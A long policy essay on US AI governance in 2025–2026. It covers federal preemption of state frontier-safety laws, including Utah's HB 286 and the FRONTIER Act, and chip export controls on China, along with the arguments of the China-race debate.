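Brandeis's argument for treating states as laboratories works only if the harm from a failed experiment stays in the state that tried it. A virus designed with a poorly guarded AI model would spread to other states. A state that attracts developers with light rules therefore creates an externality, because it gets the jobs and tax revenue while people in the other 49 states bear most of the danger.

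A safeguard that cut the chance of a $5 trillion cyberattack, Dean Ball's example, by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to the country but only about $50 million to Utahns, who make up about 1 percent of the population. Utah legislators who counted only their own voters would therefore ask for too little protection. But they could also ask for too much, because none of the leading developers is based in Utah and most of the cost would fall elsewhere. Only Congress answers to both the people who would benefit and the people who would pay.

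Catastrophic risk is one of the best cases for national rules because the danger crosses state borders. The case is weaker for chatbots that harm children, since each state can protect its own residents. But the argument only works if Congress writes a rule. If it blocks the states and then does nothing, no developer has a specific legal duty to reduce the danger. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes state laws as the only enforceable guardrails on catastrophic misuse. That is a slight exaggeration, since ordinary lawsuits and criminal law remain, but state laws are the only enforceable rules written for frontier developers.

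Thierer could answer that a bad rule may be worse than none, and that a pause gives officials time to learn. But officials learn about frontier models largely from what developers report, so a pause that blocked disclosure laws would also prevent much of that learning.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The House passed President Trump's budget bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, with a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state laws that regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. The ban would have applied to much more than frontier models. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that such a pause would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers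 On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

S&P Global (2025) reported a technology trade association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, or $60 billion a year. The pause would have to raise the yearly chance of Ball's cyberattack by 1.2 percentage points to offset that saving, and it is hard to believe that existing state laws reduce the risk by that much. But frontier laws cover only a handful of companies, so they can account for little of the $600 billion. Congress could therefore get most of the saving while leaving those laws in place.

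Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, attacked the moratorium as amnesty for AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies campaigned against it too. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn then withdrew, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* describes as a five-year pause by then.

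The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the pause, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. People can also fear AI and still want the federal government to deal with it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the pause, later contradicted Trump by saying that AI risk was not a hoax.

In November Trump asked Congress to attach a national AI standard to the annual defense bill or pass one separately, but Congress again declined. Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon, warned that giving control of AI to technology companies and "an ineffective Congress would be a disaster for the President," according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

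Trump acted alone on December 11 by issuing an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Two other agencies were to look for ways to preempt state laws under their existing powers, one of them by considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

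Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied, correctly, that an executive order cannot override state legislation, though Congress could. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the pork decision will make that difficult. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah also defended the states' role in protecting children and families from AI.

The order could still work without a court victory. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over it. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Businesses had been asking Colorado to soften the law since 2024, so the suits may not have been decisive.

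### Utah's HB 286

Utah was a harder test of the administration's position than Colorado, which has a Democratic governor and whose law had little to do with catastrophe. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier safety bill.

The January 28 substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer would have to publish a public safety plan and follow it. If it ran a popular chatbot that children were likely to use, it would also need a child protection plan. It would report to a state office every three months on the risks from models it used internally. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

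Fiefia's Utah bill makes an important improvement on California's law. It would count a loss of control as a critical incident if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. The bill could well have required a report of the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. Its whistleblower section also defines employees broadly, while California's protects only certain safety staff.

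Under the bill, the state office could let companies follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules were at least as strict.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*. On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal reason. White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and a source told Axios that they had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

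In the December order, the administration had promised not to ask Congress to preempt state child safety laws. That promise did not cover the half of Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, so officials could have asked him to remove that half and keep the rest. Instead, they called the whole bill unfixable, which made their interest in child safety harder to believe. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* argues that the campaign against the bill also contradicted Sacks's stated goals.

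Sacks's complaint about a patchwork is weaker here too. The bill's core duties closely follow California's, and states that copy one another move toward a common standard without Congress. But the bill's child protection plans would have been extra work, and a third or fourth state might have added more.

The House majority leader, Casey Snider, set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote (UPR, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, 2026). Republican legislators responded with a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon such bills (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Fiefia said defending states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was in power, because that showed the principle was not partisan (The Next Web, 2026).

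In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary. He had campaigned against money from AI companies' political committees, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he plans to keep working on AI policy. His defiance of the White House evidently did not ruin him with Republican voters. That defiance may not be why he won, though, because the Senate president and another conservative legislator lost the same night, and KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) links the upsets partly to anger over data centers. Support for his bill also doesn't prove that Utahns fear catastrophe, since Fiefia told the story on the House floor of a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to kill himself.

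### Texas and Senator Blackburn

Texas, which is at least as conservative as Utah, made a very different choice. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, began as a broad bill similar to Colorado's, but critics of regulation got it narrowed. The final law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage violence, self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The law also allows some state rules to be suspended for companies testing new products.

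A libertarian can accept most of the Texas law because it punishes only deliberate wrongdoing. For the same reason, it offers almost no protection against catastrophe. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a power grid did not intend the attack, and nobody intends to lose control of a model. Texas does not require frontier developers to write safety plans or report incidents. It also forbids its own cities to regulate AI, so its legislators evidently see the problem with a patchwork of local rules, even though their own law adds to the patchwork among states.

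Blackburn, who led the vote against the moratorium, has proposed a national law of her own. Her 291-page discussion draft of March 18, 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would make AI developers easier to sue and repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law firm Alston & Bird finds that the draft generally reflects the White House's priorities but differs on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230.

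The administration wants a light national standard, while Blackburn would give up some state power in return for strong federal protections. Davis would similarly accept a federal law that protected children, artists, local communities and conservatives. Much of the apparent defense of states' rights in 2025 was therefore a demand for stronger federal protections. DeSantis's objection is harder to satisfy, because he wants Florida to keep its authority.

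### The search for a national standard

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under its recommendations, states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, along with control over where companies build data centers. But they could not regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon," or penalize a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model. That last rule might block parts of Florida's suit against OpenAI.

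The framework offers little in exchange on catastrophic risk. It asks Congress to ensure that security agencies understand frontier models and have plans for dealing with them. It would not require developers to test models or report accidents, and it opposes any new federal body with power to write AI rules. If Congress enacted it as written, SB 53 would probably no longer apply, and nothing would replace it.

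In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They argued in an article that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

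An expiry date on federal preemption should reassure federalists, but Congress can extend it. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

On July 23 the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which federal law would cover. The largest developers would face continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers, an idea close to Ball's, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

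The FRONTIER Act is the first of the proposals to replace the state rules it would preempt with comparable federal duties. It also shows that a national rule might give officials a power libertarians would object to. No state official can order a halt to a model under SB 53, but a single cabinet secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

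As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state frontier laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override conflicting state rules, such as Colorado's original act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law in this way. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

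Trahan has already moved toward her party's position. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 she called for "floor preemption," which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. That would suit federalists and protect people if Congress set its standard too low. But it would give Cruz and Sacks almost none of the uniformity they want, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

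Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. A court could reasonably prefer either New York's shorter deadline for incident reports or California's longer one.

Congress found a compromise for car pollution that might work here. California may set stricter standards than the federal government's if it gets a federal waiver, and other states may copy California's rules but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. An AI law on this model would let one state experiment without subjecting developers to separate rules from the other 49, though Republicans may object to choosing California.

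Any such law would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and he has spent a year trying to weaken state rules. The states are unlikely to wait for Congress. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new members of Congress take their seats.

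## Do export controls make AI safer or only keep America ahead?

Congress has passed no safety rules for American developers, but many members of both parties want to limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one such limit, 42 to 2. National-security conservatives led the effort. Some of them defend chip controls as a way to make AI safer, but the controls might only keep America ahead.

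### What the controls restrict

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and serving customers takes more. Nvidia and other American companies design the best ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply the machines that chip factories need. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that China's main difficulty is producing enough advanced chips.

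Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a license to send the most powerful chips to China. It ranks chips largely by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800.

The Trump administration has changed its mind about these limits several times. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and a few months later it allowed those sales again. In January 2026 it began to consider H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rule capped shipments at half of a chip's American sales, which Khawam says would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were likely to make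 that year. Together, that many chips could do 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in a little over three days. But Beijing told its companies to pause their orders, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under license, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell, the generation after the H200, remains off limits.

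Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips, usually through a buyer in a third country who sends them on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms, and federal investigators are examining whether chips were illegally rerouted (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

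A Chinese developer could also rent Nvidia chips in a data center in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. This was much harder to police because no chip entered China.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Commerce Department tried to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporting or transferring advanced chips now requires a license if the seller or transferor knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or in several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have until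 February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

The threshold equals about 760 H200s. A Chinese company with that many would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the rule should prevent it from training the largest models in any one rented data center. But the company could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 percent as much computing, in roughly four months. It could also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators, although training one model across separate sites is difficult.

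In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions and threatening national security. It did not mention the risk of people losing control of AI.

### The bills in the defense package

Three bills would write stricter controls into law. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed.

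- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of advanced chips they send abroad, or to monitor their inventory.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from the Dutch company ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

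The 30-day review copies the procedure for arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales and that none has succeeded, because the president can veto them. The review would mostly draw public attention to a sale, so the outright ban on Blackwell chips matters more.

Tracking is easier than it sounds. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,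 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but it has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to run Nvidia's tracking software, which makes the association's doubts less convincing.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who sponsored AI OVERWATCH in the Senate, had tried a different approach in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the January rule on the H200 adopted the GAIN AI Act's core principles.

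Banks has several allies on the right. The House Select Committee on China warned in April 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. American Compass, a conservative think tank skeptical of free trade, praised AI OVERWATCH as "how America First policy looks." FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, endorsed the bill to keep American chips out of the systems that support China's military and intelligence services.

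### Selling chips to keep China dependent

David Sacks thinks these conservatives' strategy is counterproductive. He believes a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the money to improve, while selling chips to China keeps its AI running on American hardware and gives Washington leverage. He replied "Correct" to a post on X that described AI OVERWATCH as an assault on presidential authority.

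Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, gave senators Nvidia's version of the argument that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." Many hawks accept this for every country except China. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from American Global Strategies, a consulting firm co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, treats worldwide adoption of American AI as essential. AI OVERWATCH itself would make it easier for American cloud companies to install chips in friendly countries.

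Controls do encourage China to make its own chips, as Sacks says, but China was doing so anyway, and it has not behaved as though sales would make it dependent. According to Khawam, Beijing reportedly required companies that imported Nvidia chips to buy domestic ones too. A leader of China's semiconductor association told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." Using sales as leverage also tends to be self-defeating, because a customer who knows that the seller may cut him off has a strong reason to find another supplier.

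Free traders at the Cato Institute and similar organizations have a separate objection. They usually presume that people may trade with whomever they like. They can make an exception for weapons, but they doubt that officials who control a valuable trade will restrict only weapons. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, asked whether the White House was offering "a different, transactional version of tech protectionism."

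Under the January policy, the Treasury takes 25 percent of the value of covered chips bound for China. If each H200 sold for $30,000, an illustrative price, 900,000 of them would bring in $6.75 billion. A government that earns money from every license it grants has a reason to approve sales that its security officials would refuse. From a free trader's point of view, GAIN AI had a different flaw, because it would have used national security to give American buyers priority.

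Companies on both sides of the debate also have a financial stake in it. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use those chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," a view that also suits his company's commercial interests. These interests don't show that either side's argument is wrong.

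### How much do controls slow Chinese developers?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six months behind the best public American models when it appeared in July 2026. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated that the gap could be up to nine months.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A 12-month interval would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. If each new model still came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot would fall only three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release. The gap would grow by more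 if the lack of chips also made each model worse.

The sources' account is imperfect evidence. Moonshot's forecast describes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to make it sound severe.

Chinese developers also face limits other than chips. They have often relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking this. The Business Times reports that this is partly why Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, scarcity has pushed the company to use its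 chips more efficiently.

### Denying weapons, buying time and limiting developers

National-security conservatives make three different arguments that chip controls improve safety, and the evidence for each is different.

Banks wants to keep weapons from a rival. He says the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority." This argument doesn't depend on American developers being careful, because a Chinese military with weaker AI is less able to attack American power grids or coerce the United States. Fewer chips should mean fewer AI agents looking for flaws in American networks. But controls can't keep a determined government from getting some chips, and many military uses need far fewer than training a frontier model does. If China expected to fall permanently behind, it might also become more willing to take risks over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

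Other hawks want America to have a large enough lead that it could slow down for safety. If China is nine months behind, American developers could in principle stop for three months to fix a dangerous model and still be six months ahead. UnHerd divides the hawks into those who would accelerate America and those who would obstruct China. It observes that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they lean toward obstruction.

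Export controls can buy time for safety only if American developers pause to use it, but the fear of China that justifies the controls has usually led officials to oppose delay. In May 2026 Trump called off a voluntary review of new models to protect America's lead. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has written that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," in a passage quoted by Lawfare. Banks promises "continued American AI dominance" rather than a pause. Josh Hawley is more consistent, because he proposed cutting AI ties with China in January 2025 and then, that September, proposed compulsory safety tests for American models.

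A cautious developer can't use the whole national lead for safety work on its own. Anthropic may be nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals but only weeks ahead of OpenAI, so if it slowed down, it would lose customers to OpenAI long before Moonshot caught up. In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, British testers found similar hacking abilities in an OpenAI model. American companies would have to slow down together to use their lead over China for safety work, through either a law or an agreement that the antitrust authorities tolerated. Most writers who defend chip controls as a way to gain time for safety work don't support such a law, so in practice the controls promote faster development instead.

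The argument for limiting how many developers can build dangerous systems is more convincing. Each additional developer adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake and makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models with open weights, so if controls delay those models, they also delay criminals' access to them. This benefit doesn't depend on American restraint.

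Export controls still only delay rivals. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips will match the rival's current model in about two years, and sooner if it can copy the rival's methods or train on its answers. The controls also target developers by nationality rather than by how careful they are, so they do nothing to restrain a reckless start-up in California.

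### The race as a reason to reject safety rules

People in Washington often cite the race with China as a reason to leave American developers alone. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the country pauses for safety. A 2025 Daily Caller News Foundation commentary complained that fear of extinction distracts policymakers from building the data centers and chip factories America needs to stay ahead. Modern Diplomacy's *Trump Delays AI Executive Order Amid Fears US Could Lose Ground* (2026) lists Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who pushed back against the May executive order, though Musk denied reports that he had pressured the White House directly.

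The argument is strongest if whoever builds superintelligence first gains a permanent advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was near and would arrive suddenly. But anyone who holds these beliefs has more reason to ask whether developers can control the superintelligence they build. Sacks avoids this difficulty because he doubts that any one model will leave the others behind. But if he is right, a month's delay is unlikely to make America lose the race.

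Most proposed reviews would use up only a small part of America's six-to-nine-month lead. Trump's June order allows up to 30 days of government access before release, and Senator Mark Warner's bill would require at least 45. The developer could keep working on its next model during the review. Cruz and other skeptics could fairly answer that deadlines slip and that many small rules add up. Competition with China is a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short test. It is also hard to reconcile with selling China the H200, since several hundred thousand chips could help Chinese developers more than a 30-day wait would hurt American ones.

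Kevin Frazier of Cato wants America to lead in AI, but he argues that supporting AI doesn't require recklessness. He would give hospitals and banks time to prepare before everyone can use the AI models that are best at hacking.

#### Theft

Some safety rules, such as requiring labs to protect model weights from theft, would help America win. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model take up three terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A rival would still need chips to run the model, but only a small fraction of the number used to train it. A single theft could therefore erase a lead that chip controls had taken years to build.

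A conservative who wants America to stay ahead in AI has good reason to support security standards for frontier developers, including background checks, limits on who can access model weights, and tests in which outsiders try to break in. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. A libertarian might answer that companies already want to protect their most valuable property. They do, but a company will probably spend too little on security because it considers only its own losses from a theft, not the harm to national security.

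The Biden administration's last export rule would have required licenses to send the weights of some advanced models abroad, but the November rule formally repealed that requirement. The repeal matters little for theft, because spies would ignore a licensing requirement.

#### Agreements with China

The race argument usually assumes that China will not slow down no matter what America does, but this has never been tested. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what both now call "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, while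 Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American rule against remote access took effect the same day. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

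Xi's offer may be partly tactical, since a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. But he also has reason to fear an AI system that the Communist Party can't control, so the two governments share some interests. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that America should compete with China while cooperating with it on common dangers. A more recent commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation goes further and suggests a bargain that would cover Taiwan's exports, a joint task force against rogue AI swarms, and a safety pledge on self-improving AI.

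Any serious limit on training would require each side to check how the other was using its chips. The tracking in the Chip Security Act could help, because inspectors who know where chips are can ask what the chips are computing. The tracking would cover only American chips, so Sacks's policy of keeping China on Nvidia hardware could make a safety agreement easier to verify. But Beijing already cited security concerns when it told companies not to buy the H20, and it would probably resist chips that report their location to the United States.
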